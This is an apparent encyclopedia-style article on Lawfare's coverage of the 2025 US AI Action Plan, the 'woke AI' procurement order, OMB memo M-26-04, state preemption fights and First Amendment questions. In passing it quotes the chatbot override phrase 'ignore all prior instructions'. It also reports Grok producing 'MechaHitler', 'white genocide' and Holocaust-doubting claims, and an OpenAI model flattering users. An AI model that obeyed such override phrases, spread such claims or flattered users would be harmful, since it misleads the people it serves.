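# Lawfare on the 2025 AI Action Plan and the July 2025 Executive Orders

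## The AI Action Plan, the three executive orders and what Lawfare published

On July 23, 2025, the White House published America's AI Action Plan, which contains about 90 recommendations to federal agencies on artificial intelligence. On the same day, President Donald Trump signed three executive orders on political bias in the AI that the government buys, exports of American AI, and permits for data centers. Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security, covered the plan and the orders over the following weeks in articles and in Scaling Laws, a podcast it makes with the University of Texas School of Law. The Lawfare Institute publishes Lawfare in cooperation with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank.

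An executive order is a written directive from the president to officials of the executive branch. A president can use one to direct how agencies use the powers and discretion Congress has given them, but not to repeal a statute or spend money Congress has not appropriated, and the next president can revoke it. The AI Action Plan has even less force. *President Trump's AI Action Plan* (Rubin, Damle and colleagues, 2025), a law firm's summary, describes the 28-page document as not formally binding, so a recommendation has an effect only once an agency acts on it.

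### Origin and structure of the plan

President Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI required developers of the most powerful models to report safety tests to the government. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*. Days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which directed officials to review what agencies had done under Biden's order and to write a plan to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". A public consultation opened in February and drew over 10,000 responses, according to the R Street Institute's *Trump's 'Woke AI' Efforts Should Focus on the Real Problem*.

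The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) has three pillars. Under the first, "Accelerate AI Innovation", agencies are to find and repeal regulations that "unnecessarily hinder AI development or deployment" (quoted in TIME). Georgetown Law's analysis highlights two more recommendations: a review of past Federal Trade Commission orders against companies, and a rule that the government buy language models only from developers who keep them free of "top-down ideological bias".

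The second pillar is infrastructure, mainly data centers and the electricity they need. Inside Climate News' *Trump's AI Action Plan Waives Federal Environmental Rules* describes a proposed nationwide Clean Water Act permit that would let companies build data centers without first notifying the public about the effects on local water. The White House also recommended opening federal land to data center builders.

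The third pillar covers diplomacy and security. The Biden administration had relied on restricting exports of advanced chips, while the new plan promotes sales of American AI abroad, a change that the think tank CNAS (2025) traces in its notes on the text. The plan still recommends tighter controls on chipmaking equipment, as Sam Winter-Levy points out in Just Security's *Assessing the Trump Administration's AI Action Plan*. It also recommends that companies that make DNA to order screen for malicious customers, according to Baker McKenzie's *What the New White House AI Action Plan and Executive Order Mean*.

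### Language models, procurement and the three orders

A large language model is a program that its developer trains on an enormous body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. The developer then trains this base model further on selected examples so that it answers questions usefully and declines some requests. Finally, the developer writes a system prompt, a set of instructions that the software adds to whatever the user types. A company can rewrite a system prompt in minutes and give different customers different versions, while retraining a base model takes far more time and money.

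Procurement is the government's purchase of goods and services for its own use. A procurement rule applies to a company through its contract, and a company that dislikes the terms can decline to sell.

The White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), the "woke AI" order, requires the language models that agencies buy to meet two Unbiased AI Principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Trump gave the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that instructs agencies on such matters, 120 days to write guidance.

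The export order, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (White House, 2025), gave the Commerce Department 90 days to set up a program for full-stack export packages. These packages bundle chips, data systems, models, security and applications for American companies to sell abroad.

The permitting order, "Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure", revoked Biden's January 2025 order on AI infrastructure. The American Public Power Association reports that agencies had ten days to identify categorical exclusions, which are types of project that need no detailed review under the National Environmental Policy Act.

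### What Lawfare published

Lawfare's main pieces on the plan and the orders appeared within about three weeks:

- July 24: Frazier, Egan and colleagues (2025), in *Rapid Response to the AI Action Plan*, a panel with the policy analysts Janet Egan, Jessica Brandt, Neil Chilson and Tim Fist, welcomed much of the plan and said that its value would depend on execution.
- July 28: Frazier (2025), in *What Comes Next in AI Regulation?*, argued that the plan pleased so many camps partly because it put off hard choices about priorities.
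- August 1: Frazier, Rozenshtein and DiResta (2025), in *Renée DiResta and Alan Rozenshtein on the 'Woke AI' Executive Order*, found the order's working sections much milder than its preamble.
- Early August: Alan Rozenshtein concluded that the same order is probably constitutional and its principles reasonable, in an article that a law professors' blog quotes in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Evaluating the 'Woke AI' Executive Order*.
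- Mid-August: Frazier, Rozenshtein and Ball (2025), in *Navigating AI Policy*, gave Dean Ball, who led the drafting of the plan, room to argue that American institutions can adapt to AI through practical steps, without a big new law.

Most of the legal analysis concerns the "woke AI" order. The main Lawfare source on exports and permits is the July 24 panel, recorded within hours of the plan's release. Its host, Lawfare senior editor Kevin Frazier, expected an executive order to add detail on ideological bias, and Chilson said he was curious to see that order. The panel's remarks on exports and permits are therefore first reactions to the plan, not analysis of the orders. A later podcast, *Export Controls* (Rozenshtein, Egan and colleagues, 2025), covers a separate matter, the legality of Trump's chip deal with Nvidia and AMD.

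Two contributors have relevant ties. Ball recorded his interview on his last day at the White House, where he had finished a first draft of the Action Plan by early May and then negotiated the text with agencies until July. He knew the drafters' intentions firsthand, but he was also defending his own work. Rozenshtein was a law professor at the University of Minnesota when he wrote about the "woke AI" order, and has since gone on leave to work at Anthropic, an AI developer.

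The panel also noted what the plan omits. Fist, of the Institute for Progress, pointed out that the word "immigration" does not appear. The plan also doesn't address whether developers may train models on copyrighted work, although OpenAI had asked for protection on that point in March. Georgetown Law's analysis treats this omission as a snub to the industry. Chilson's explanation is more modest and probably better. The executive branch has few ways to influence copyright policy, so a plan of executive action could include little about it.

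### Federal money and "burdensome" state AI rules

The plan addressed state law almost at once. Route Fifty's *Trump's AI Action Plan targets states with 'burdensome' regulations* quotes the passage, which says federal money for AI should not go to states with "burdensome AI regulations that waste these funds". It adds that states should remain free to pass "prudent laws that are not unduly restrictive to innovation". OMB was to work with agencies that run discretionary funding programs, in which the agency has some choice over who gets the money. Those agencies should consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" and limit funding where its rules might make the funding less effective. The plan also recommended that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) examine whether state AI rules interfere with its duties under the Communications Act of 1934.

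Congress had just fought over the same question. Republicans had put a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI rules into a large budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 three weeks before the plan came out, as the Center for American Progress recounts. More than 140 groups, including unions and artists' organizations, wrote to Trump that the funding recommendation was the moratorium in another form. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who supported the recommendation, also called it consistent with the moratorium, but added that Congress would still have to legislate.

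Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute and a former Federal Trade Commission official, told the panel of Frazier and colleagues that the recommendation borrowed language from the Senate's version of the moratorium. But he found it "pretty soft", with "a lot of squishiness", and would have liked it stronger. The text supports his description, since agencies are only to "consider" a state's rules, "consistent with applicable law", and the plan doesn't list offending laws or specify a sum of money. Fist did not expect the recommendation to slow the states down much. By his count, state legislators introduced about 600 AI bills in 2024, and by mid-2025 that year's total was already approaching double that.

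Ball went further in his interview with Frazier and colleagues, saying that the provisions were narrow and aimed mainly at the most heavily regulatory bills then moving through the states. He said they had nothing to do with state laws on deepfakes and impersonation. He also separated them from Trump's call, in the speech announcing the plan, for Congress to pass a single national framework that would override state rules. His account is good evidence of what the drafters wanted, but an official applying the recommendation would have had only the text, which names no exception for deepfake laws or anything else. Tech Policy Press' *Trump AI Action Plan Raises Legal Questions, Potentially Violates Constitution* lists what a hostile reader could fit under "hinder": civil rights reporting, privacy laws, and even zoning rules that affect where data centers go.

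Although the recommendation was softly worded, Frazier called it a lightning rod in his July 28 article and said it had revived the moratorium debate. He expected resistance from Democratic governors and from Republicans who defend state powers. He noted that the recommendation raised legal questions but did not analyze them.

*The AI Action Plan and Federalism*, published by Just Security, another law and security publication, begins with the separation of powers. The Constitution gives the power to spend to Congress, and the executive may not add conditions to grants that Congress never authorized. The essay treats the Senate vote as proof that Congress did not want this condition. That inference is less secure than the rest of the argument, because courts usually give little weight to failed bills when they interpret existing statutes. However, when the Supreme Court stopped President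 Truman from seizing steel mills in 1952, Justice Black's opinion did mention that Congress had earlier refused to grant such a power. The strength of the objection also depends on the program. It is very strong where Congress has fixed the grant criteria itself, but an agency may have some room to consider state law if Congress has let it choose among applicants on broad criteria.

The essay next argues that the FCC lacks the power to override state AI laws, because only valid federal law can do that and nothing in the Communications Act gives the commission authority over AI. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. They also require clear authorization from Congress on questions of great economic and political significance. Critics and more sympathetic observers largely agree about the FCC's authority. Bloomberg Government's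 *Trump Plan Thwarting State AI Laws to Spur Preemption Fights* found no precedent for the FCC having this kind of direct power.

The Supreme Court requires that conditions on federal grants to states be unambiguous, related to the purpose of the money, and not coercive. A Just Security essay finds problems with the funding condition on all three counts, and gives the example of a state that regulates AI in hiring and then loses a transportation grant for improving traffic flow. It concedes that the condition could be applied more narrowly. Goodman, one of Bloomberg Government's interviewees, thought that AI-related conditions on new money for things like data centers and power generation would probably survive a state's challenge. The two views are compatible, because a condition on a new AI grant, with terms stated in advance, is much easier to defend than a cut to existing money for an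 unrelated purpose.

In December 2025, after a second attempt to override state AI laws failed in Congress, this time in the annual defense bill, Trump signed an order titled "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence". Rozenshtein, Frazier and Jakub Kraus discussed it on a Lawfare podcast. The order directed the Commerce Department to list state AI laws that conflict with federal policy, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*. States with "onerous" laws would lose access to federal broadband program money not needed for building networks. According to the National Law Review, agencies also had to assess whether to make discretionary grants depend on a state not enacting such laws, or not enforcing those it already had.

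The softness that Chilson noticed lasted less than five months. A published list would partly answer the complaint about vagueness, since a state could see whether its law was on it. The other objections grew stronger. Congress created the broadband program to connect homes and businesses to the internet, a purpose that has little connection to a state's AI rules. The Center for American Progress called the order the "most legally dubious effort yet".

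In 2026 the administration again sought action from Congress while also pressing individual states. On March 20 it announced a National Policy Framework for AI and asked Congress to act on it within the year. Frazier, Toner and Ball (2026) discuss the framework in the podcast *Trump's New AI Framework with Helen Toner & Dean Ball*. In Utah, Republican legislator Doug Fiefia's bill on the most advanced AI models died in the state senate after the administration sent a letter opposing it. Fiefia then unseated a sitting state senator, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports. By late November technology companies had lost preemption fights in the US Senate and in Connecticut, and Congress was considering a federal floor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A floor normally means minimum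 rules that states may exceed, which is close to the opposite of a moratorium. In early December a Utah lawmaker, an industry representative and a privacy advocate were still debating federal preemption, as Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

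## What the "woke AI" order requires and whether a model can be neutral

The "woke AI" order is short, and its sections differ widely in tone. Section 1 gives Trump's reasons for the order. Sections 3 and 4 set out the two Unbiased AI Principles and how OMB and the agencies are to apply them.

### The text of the order

In section 1, the White House calls diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) one of the "most pervasive and destructive" ideologies that can distort AI output. Its description of DEI includes falsification, such as suppressing facts about race or sex, but also the mere "incorporation" of concepts like critical race theory, unconscious bias and systemic racism. The White House gives three unnamed models as examples. One changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings in images. Another would not generate images celebrating the achievements of white people,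 though it did for other races. The third produced the claim that a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse.

Section 3 sets out two principles in much calmer language. The truth-seeking principle requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The ideological neutrality principle requires a model to be a nonpartisan tool that does not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers may not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments in a model's answers unless the user's prompt calls for those judgments or the user can readily see them.

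The order's requirement is narrower than much of the coverage suggested. Oremus (2025) wrote in *Trump is targeting 'woke AI.' Here's what that means* that the order bars agencies from buying models that promote DEI. But under the wording of section 3, a model can write a strong defense of DEI when a user asks for one and still comply. A model that unintentionally picked up a political slant from its training data probably also complies, at least with the rule for developers.

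Section 4 softens the principles further. Trump told OMB to account for technical limitations, to give vendors latitude in how they comply, and to make exceptions "as appropriate" for national security systems, such as those for intelligence or military command. OMB also had to let vendors meet the neutrality principle's requirement to be transparent about ideological judgments by disclosing the system prompt, specifications, evaluations or similar documents. In the August 1 podcast of Frazier and colleagues, Rozenshtein took this to mean that a company that discloses its system prompt counts as ideologically neutral. That reading is a little generous, because a separate sentence still requires the model to be neutral and nonpartisan, and the truth-seeking principle has no disclosure option.

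Agencies must write the principles into new contracts. If a vendor breaks them and fails to fix the problem in a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for the cost of removing the model. Section 5 gives outsiders no enforceable rights, so a citizen or competitor who thinks an agency has bought a biased model cannot sue under the order.

### An order with two voices

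Rozenshtein said on the podcast that section 1 and the rest of the order read "as if written by two entirely different people". He suspected they had been, though he stressed that he had no inside information. His main evidence was that section 2 defines "agency" and "LLM" but not "DEI" or "woke", a strange omission in an order meant to keep both out of government. He thought the drafters had written section 1 to satisfy a MAGA audience and then kept it separate from the provisions that matter. Renée DiResta, a Georgetown researcher and Lawfare contributing editor, compared the later sections to "ignore all prior instructions", the phrase people type to make a chatbot disregard what it was told earlier.

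In the article that The Volokh Conspiracy quotes, Rozenshtein concluded from this structure that the order shows "the compromises necessary when trying to make rational policy under an irrational regime".

Some evidence supports his guess about authorship. A supporter of the order wrote in City Journal that he had worked with officials, including Trump's AI adviser David Sacks, to define the problem of ideologically skewed AI. His list of "woke" concepts (critical race theory, transgenderism and DEI) closely matches the one in section 1 of the order. But helping to define the problem doesn't mean he drafted the order, and his account doesn't reveal who wrote which part.

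The separation is also incomplete. The neutrality principle's only example of a dogma is DEI, which the order describes only in section 1. An official who relied on that description might fail a model for treating systemic racism as real. Rozenshtein called the order relatively reasonable "if you ignore" section 1, so his favorable judgment depends on officials ignoring it too.

### Two senses of neutrality

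Rozenshtein liked most of the truth-seeking principle, though he would have cut the word "objectivity", which philosophers have argued over for centuries. Language models sometimes produce fluent but false statements, and he thought it useful to push developers toward models that indicate how uncertain their answers are.

Rozenshtein found neutrality harder, and distinguished two meanings of the word. In everyday use it often means a kind of procedural liberalism, in which a model is tolerant, open-minded and willing to discuss a wide range of opinion. Such a model still has commitments, since it is not neutral about intolerance. He considered it a reasonable choice for the government of a liberal democracy, and one developers would mostly make anyway because few customers want a divisive ideology pushed on them. In the strict sense, a neutral model would give answers that reflect no worldview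 at all. He said this is impossible, because models learn from human writing and no philosopher has found a neutral standpoint from which to judge values. He worried that people would read the order and assume engineers could build such a model.

He had made a longer version of this argument a year earlier with two other law professors, in *Generative Baseline Hell and the Regulation of Machine-Learning Foundation Models* (Grimmelmann, Reid and Rozenshtein, 2024). They start from the point that nobody can call a system biased without a baseline to measure it against. Some technologies have a plausible baseline. An internet provider, for example, can pass on every packet of data without regard to its content. A search engine can't be neutral in that way, because it has to rank results, and there is no correct ranking of cute cat videos. A language model is even more open-ended, because it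 composes its answers instead of choosing among existing pages.

Removing the system prompt does not make a model neutral, because the developer has already chosen the training data and human raters have already taught the model which answers count as good. The article gives the example of a model that almost always shows white men when a user asks for a picture of a doctor, because its training data underrepresent everyone else. The developer makes a choice either by leaving that result alone or by adding an instruction to vary the pictures, which might bring them closer to the real profession or might overshoot.

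This is a persuasive argument against strict neutrality, but it doesn't show that every complaint of bias is empty, and the article doesn't claim that it does. The article argues that standards become clearer as the use becomes more specific. For example, a chatbot that a school uses to teach history fails if it shows racially diverse Nazi soldiers. That point favors the order more than the article's title suggests, because agencies often buy software for a defined job. Standards are less clear when an agency buys a general chatbot for its whole staff.

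Even the tolerant kind of neutrality requires choices. Grimmelmann and colleagues borrow three versions of political balance from Taylor Sorensen and collaborators. A model could express views in proportion to how common they are in the population, adopt whatever perspective a user requests, or describe the range of reasonable positions on each question. A user who wants a conservative answer would find a range of positions irritating, while someone worried about political bubbles would object to a model that adopts each user's perspective. The order does not specify which version agencies should buy.

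### Gemini, Grok and disputed facts

Google's Gemini images of early 2024 are the best-known case behind the order. When a user asked for a German soldier from 1943, Gemini returned pictures that included an Asian woman and a Black man in Nazi uniforms. Google soon stopped it from generating images of people. Rozenshtein blamed a clumsy hidden instruction to make results diverse, and said Gemini was a bad model that gave users what they didn't want.

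Those pictures were historically wrong, so one can criticize them without a theory of neutrality. Publishing the instruction would not have corrected them. Another complaint from the same weeks fits the tolerant sense of neutrality better. Critics showed that Gemini would praise Democratic politicians but not Republican ones, which is unequal treatment of similar requests regardless of the politicians' merits.

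Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, went wrong in the other political direction in July 2025. According to DiResta, xAI had instructed it in the system prompt not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Grok ended up calling itself "MechaHitler". That is easy to condemn under a tolerant liberal standard, but strict neutrality gives no reason to prefer any other worldview. The case also shows a weakness in the disclosure option. xAI publishes Grok's system prompts, for which DiResta gave it credit, but an official who read the prompt without testing the model could have approved it, because a demand for well-substantiated claims looks compatible with truth-seeking.

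Climate and vaccines are harder because political groups disagree about facts. DiResta pointed out that many people on the right now believe the false claim that vaccines cause autism. If a tester defines neutrality as equal distance from two parties' views, a model loses points for giving the correct answer. The order's text favors accuracy here because it lists "scientific inquiry" among a model's priorities. A tolerant model can state that humans are warming the climate while giving several views on a carbon tax. But someone still has to decide which questions are factual. According to DiResta, Grok had been quite a good fact-checker when it treated scientific journals and mainstream outlets as authoritative. Musk objected to some of its answers, said it relied too much on certain sources, and promised a fix. DiResta thought Grok's answers on high-profile topics had since shifted significantly,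 though she gave no measurements.

### Measuring bias and deciding what is true

DiResta mentioned projects at Stanford, the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology and the Santa Fe Institute that study political bias in models, for example by checking how closely their answers match party positions. Researchers could publish scores, much as NewsGuard rates news outlets. She called the design of such tests "kind of a fraught question", for the reason the vaccine example illustrates. She preferred to show people how a model has been set up and let them choose.

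The July 24 panel of Frazier and colleagues discussed the same problem by looking at the AI Action Plan's wording. Chilson noted that the plan targets "top-down" ideological bias. He took this to mean bias that developers deliberately add, not the biases that any set of training data contains. This narrower target reassured him as a free-speech advocate, since nobody can eliminate all bias. He also thought top-down bias was easier to fix, because developers often introduce it through direct instructions to a finished model.

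Fist was less confident. He said the field had no reliable way to make a model stick to a definition of objective truth, which he treated as a separate problem from defining it. Both men cited Grok, Chilson as evidence that people can trace bad behavior to an instruction fairly easily, and Fist as evidence that developers can't dependably control their models. Both can be right, since xAI could find and delete a bad instruction after the fact but had evidently failed to predict its effect. Chilson's distinction is also less clear in practice, because any decision about how much to trust scientific journals relative to social media posts comes from the top.

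Jessica Brandt of the Council on Foreign Relations asked who should be the arbiter of objective truth. She called the "woke AI" material "predictable and silly and unhelpful", and suspected it might be largely for show. She also noted that the plan called for removing the words "misinformation", "climate change" and "DEI" from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) risk management framework. She found a government list of banned words an odd way to protect free speech. Her example gives a reason to doubt that officials would apply a neutrality rule evenly, although editing a government document differs from rejecting a vendor's model.

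### Memo M-26-04

OMB issued its guidance, memo M-26-04, on December 11, 2025, three weeks after the order's deadline. In the memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, OMB director Russell Vought (2025) restated the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI". This is the best evidence so far for Rozenshtein's view that the people carrying out the order would disregard section 1.

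Vought did not define neutrality or set a score that a model must reach. He told agencies to get enough information from vendors to judge compliance for themselves. Every request for bids on a language model must ask for at least four things:

- the developer's acceptable use policy, which sets out permitted and forbidden uses;
- a model, system or data card, a document that typically summarizes training, known risks and test results;
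- guides or tutorials for users;
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles.

An agency that wants more assurance can ask for further information, such as the system prompt, the content filters, bias test results, any training done abroad and any changes made to satisfy a foreign government's rules. One test Vought suggested uses pairs of prompts on political topics. A tester might request a speech for a policy and a speech against it, then compare their quality. This would catch Gemini's uneven praise of politicians, but it works poorly for questions with a correct answer.

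Disclosing the system prompt is thus optional, although the order had offered it as a main way to comply. An agency can buy a model without seeing the text that Rozenshtein and DiResta most wanted companies to reveal. But Vought also allowed for standards to depend on how a model is used. He said that truth-seeking will probably matter more than neutrality for a tool that summarizes cybersecurity incidents, and that public-facing models may need extra documentation.

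The memo exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply it to them where practicable. It also exempts models that agencies get under free open-source licenses, but officials should still check those against the principles. Contracts should identify the relevant requirements as material to payment, which makes it easier to end a contract when a vendor refuses to correct a violation. Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their policies, and the memo lapses after two years unless OMB extends it.

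### Hickok's criticisms

Two weeks after that deadline, Lawfare published *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (Hickok, 2026), by Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy. Hickok supported the goal of unbiased government AI but argued that M-26-04 leaves vendors to evaluate themselves, because it accepts their own test scores and specifies so little about model cards that a company can supply generic ones. She noted that xAI released Grok 4 without a card and that its card for Grok 4.1 did not contain the word "bias". An earlier OMB memo required independent evaluation of AI purchases, but M-26-04 does not mention such evaluation.

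She also objected that users' complaints go to the vendor, which has a conflict of interest. She is only partly right, because Vought required agencies to set up their own process for employees to report violations. Members of the public who use a government chatbot aren't guaranteed such a process.

Her strongest point is that agencies need to change existing contracts only "to the extent practicable". That phrase comes from Trump's order rather than OMB, and Vought narrowed the exception by telling agencies to change a contract before using any option to extend it. But most of the major developers already had federal contracts. xAI had signed an 18-month deal in September 2025 to supply Grok at 42 cents per agency, so the old terms could last into 2027.

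Grok was still widely used when Hickok wrote, including on a Defense Department platform open to more than 3 million people. Her organization and others had warned OMB that Grok had promoted the claim of a "white genocide" in South Africa and cast doubt on the Holocaust's death toll. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told senators that selling the government an untruthful model would bring "pretty harsh" repercussions, but Hickok found no sign of any. She acknowledged that outsiders can't see how the government's version of Grok behaves, so her evidence shows that serious public complaints had led to no visible review, but not that the model broke the rules.

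### How agencies have applied the memo

Agencies have moved slowly and in different directions. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth barred his department from using models with ideological "tuning" and told it to use models "free from usage policy constraints", according to Techdirt's *Trump's Two-Faced AI Policy*. Developers tune every chatbot, and Grimmelmann and colleagues' argument implies that no tuning is free of values, so in practice the ban can only cover tuning that the department considers ideological. The Energy Department sent its contracting officers instructions in *Acquisition Letter No. AL-2026-05*, dated May 8, 2026, about two months after OMB's deadline.

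The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts that many agencies use, published drafts of a standard clause on March 6 and June 17 (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*). Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies seriously objected to the June draft, and some of their objections were about the Unbiased AI Principles, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026).

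GSA then dropped most of the disputed language. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the term "unbiased AI principles" has nearly disappeared from the version issued at the end of September, along with the ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgments. Contractors must instead use "reasonable efforts" to make their models answer factual questions accurately and must acknowledge uncertainty. The government may run its own automated tests for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and may suspend a model at any time. Contractors have seven days to report a material change that makes a model's output more biased. If the government ends a contract for cause, the contractor's liability for removal costs is capped at 25% of the affected order.

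The right to test partly addresses Hickok's complaint about self-evaluation, but GSA has not promised to use it. Contracting officers still decide whether to change existing contracts. *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026) reports that some commenters on the drafts were relieved but still worried about how the clause would work in practice.

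The Pentagon kept the language that GSA removed. On October 20, its contracting policy chief, John Tenaglia, sent buyers templates to "document, solicit, and enforce these Unbiased AI Principles" and reminded them that compliance is mandatory, according to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026). Each part of the department may adapt the wording to the risk of each purchase. A company could therefore sell the same model to the Pentagon under an explicit neutrality term and through GSA under a clause that mostly concerns factual accuracy.

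## Whether the "woke AI" order violates the First Amendment

The First Amendment bars the government from suppressing speech because of its viewpoint, and the "woke AI" order names a viewpoint that Trump dislikes. But the order governs what agencies buy, and a buyer has to choose between products. Hughes (2025), in *Vast procurement powers of US on display*, expected the order to have First Amendment implications despite the government's broad authority over its purchases. In the August 1 podcast of Frazier and colleagues, Rozenshtein explained why he thought a challenge would be very hard to win.

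He argued that the government may take sides when it speaks for itself and when it buys a tool for its own use. The order covers only the models that agencies buy, and vendors can easily comply by disclosing their system prompts. He predicted that vendors would adjust those prompts for government customers and leave the underlying models alone, so the public would notice little change.

### The government as speaker and buyer

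Under the government speech doctrine, a health department can campaign against smoking without also funding a campaign in favor of it. Rozenshtein's main authority for the doctrine was *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), in which the Supreme Court voted 5 to 4 to uphold a rule for clinics in a federal family planning program. The clinics could not use the program's money to counsel patients about abortion or refer them for one. The Court reasoned that the government could fund one activity and not another, and that a clinic could still discuss abortion in a separate program with other money. Rozenshtein described the rule as a ban on funding providers that also offered abortions or abortion counseling. The actual rule was narrower, and it survived in large part because it left clinics free to discuss abortion outside the program.

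Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit, objected that the order isn't itself neutral because it rules out ideas such as critical race theory and systemic racism but no right-leaning ones. He suspected that officials would call any information about transgender care "woke", which is "inherently a point of view", as Jewish World Review quotes him. David Sacks, who designed the order with White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, told reporters that "really DEI is the main one", according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

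Jain is right that the order is one-sided, but one-sidedness is a constitutional problem only if the government is restricting someone else's speech. An agency allowed to publish a report attacking DEI may also decline to buy software that promotes it. Jain warned about imposing a viewpoint on private companies' tools, and he said the risk of a challenge would depend on how officials carried out the order.

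His objection therefore depends on whether a purchase is like government speech. The comparison works well for a chatbot on an agency's website, which gives the public the agency's answers much as a brochure would. It works less well when an employee asks a model to summarize a file, because the agency isn't communicating with anyone. The result is probably the same, though, because an agency can choose textbooks for its training courses partly for their content, and it is hard to see why software should be different.

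*Legal Services Corp. v. Velazquez* (2001) is a harder case for the government. Congress paid for lawyers to represent poor clients but barred them from challenging existing welfare laws. The Supreme Court struck down the restriction, also by 5 votes to 4, because a legal aid lawyer speaks for the client, not the government. Rozenshtein recalled the case as protecting the lawyers' "own different speech", but the restriction applied to the cases the government was funding. A condition can therefore be unconstitutional even inside a federal program if the program exists to help private people speak, which is not the purpose of most agency software.

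### Conditions that reach beyond the purchase

Nobody has a First Amendment right to a federal contract, but the government may not require a company to give up its free speech rights to get one. Lawyers call such a requirement an unconstitutional condition. The leading recent case is *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013). The Supreme Court voted 6 to 2 to strike down a requirement that groups taking federal money to fight HIV and AIDS abroad adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. (Rozenshtein, speaking from memory, said the condition was about promoting abstinence.) The government may decide what its program will pay for, but this condition made each group profess a belief as its own, even in work it paid for with private money.

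The order is on the safe side of that line. According to Rozenshtein, some people feared before Trump signed it that it would ban the government from buying from any company that offered a "woke" model to the public, which he said would have been "a huge deal". The AI Action Plan gave some basis for that fear because its procurement recommendation referred to developers' "systems", which could include public ones, but the order is narrower.

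Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, still saw the order as pressure on private speech. *Trump's order to make chatbots anti-woke is unconstitutional, senator says* reports that he urged the chief executives of the major AI companies to fight it. But a company normally has no constitutional claim merely because it changed a product to please a big customer. A threat would be different, because the Supreme Court held in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may not coerce private companies into cutting ties with an advocacy group in order to suppress its views.

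One of Rozenshtein's predictions lends Markey some support. He expected no company to sue over the order, because a company that hopes to sell the government an enormous AI system would rather not take the government to court. Such a company might also be reluctant to let its public chatbot give answers that annoy the White House, even if no official ever asked for changes.

### Disclosure and the models the public uses

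DiResta asked on the podcast whether the government could compel companies to disclose their system prompts. Rozenshtein pointed to *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court let the state require him to disclose this because the disclosure was "purely factual and uncontroversial" and reasonably related to preventing deception. Rozenshtein noted that tobacco companies, by contrast, have successfully fought graphic warning images by arguing that they went beyond plain facts.

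Rozenshtein thought a system prompt was clearly factual, and would have defended even a separate law requiring every company to publish its prompts. That may be too confident, because in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that California probably could not make social media companies report how they define categories such as hate speech and disinformation. A system prompt can contain similar judgments, although a company would only have to publish what it had already written. His other reason, that a buyer can reasonably ask what it is buying, is stronger.

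Disclosure has mattered less than he expected, because memo M-26-04 made it optional and suggested testing models' answers. A vendor that expects a test has more reason to change its model's behavior than one that only has to publish a document.

He expected vendors to leave their base models alone, partly because system prompts are much easier to change and disclose. He also argued that developers have limited control over what a model learns from most of the internet, and that larger models seem to be converging on similar results. He accepted that if he was wrong and the order had "huge spillover effects" on what ordinary users see, someone could base a First Amendment argument on them.

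The Brennan Center expected such effects. It argued that a student who asks ChatGPT about climate change will probably get answers similar to those an Environmental Protection Agency employee gets when evaluating grant applications. It also conceded that companies might placate the administration by calling their models neutral without changing them much. Government Executive's *Trump’s order to remove ‘woke’ AI from government may have ‘downstream impacts’* (2025) reports similar worries about a chilling effect on speech.

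Rozenshtein's account also leaves out the further training that developers do after building a base model. DiResta said this was the stage where she had seen people raise First Amendment concerns. As an example of how hard it can be to change a trait at that stage, Frazier said OpenAI had to work hard to stop one of its models from flattering users. If a vendor adjusts political behavior through this training, running a separate version for the government costs more than swapping a prompt, so the vendor has more reason to give everyone the same model. The Brennan Center and Rozenshtein were both making predictions, and none of this proves that the order has changed public models.

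### One vendor with two models

Chilson thought the government could pursue its goals by constitutional or unconstitutional means. The difference is easier to see in an example from the podcast, in which Frazier imagined a company that sells one model to agencies and another, "Woke GPT", to the public.

If an agency rejects the government model because it keeps adding political commentary to budget summaries, the agency is judging the product, and the company has no good First Amendment claim. It doesn't matter how political Woke GPT is, because the order doesn't cover it.

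Suppose the company finds maintaining two models too expensive and gives everyone the government version. The public loses a product that some people liked, but the company made that decision to save money. A lawsuit would probably fail unless the company could show that officials had pushed for this result.

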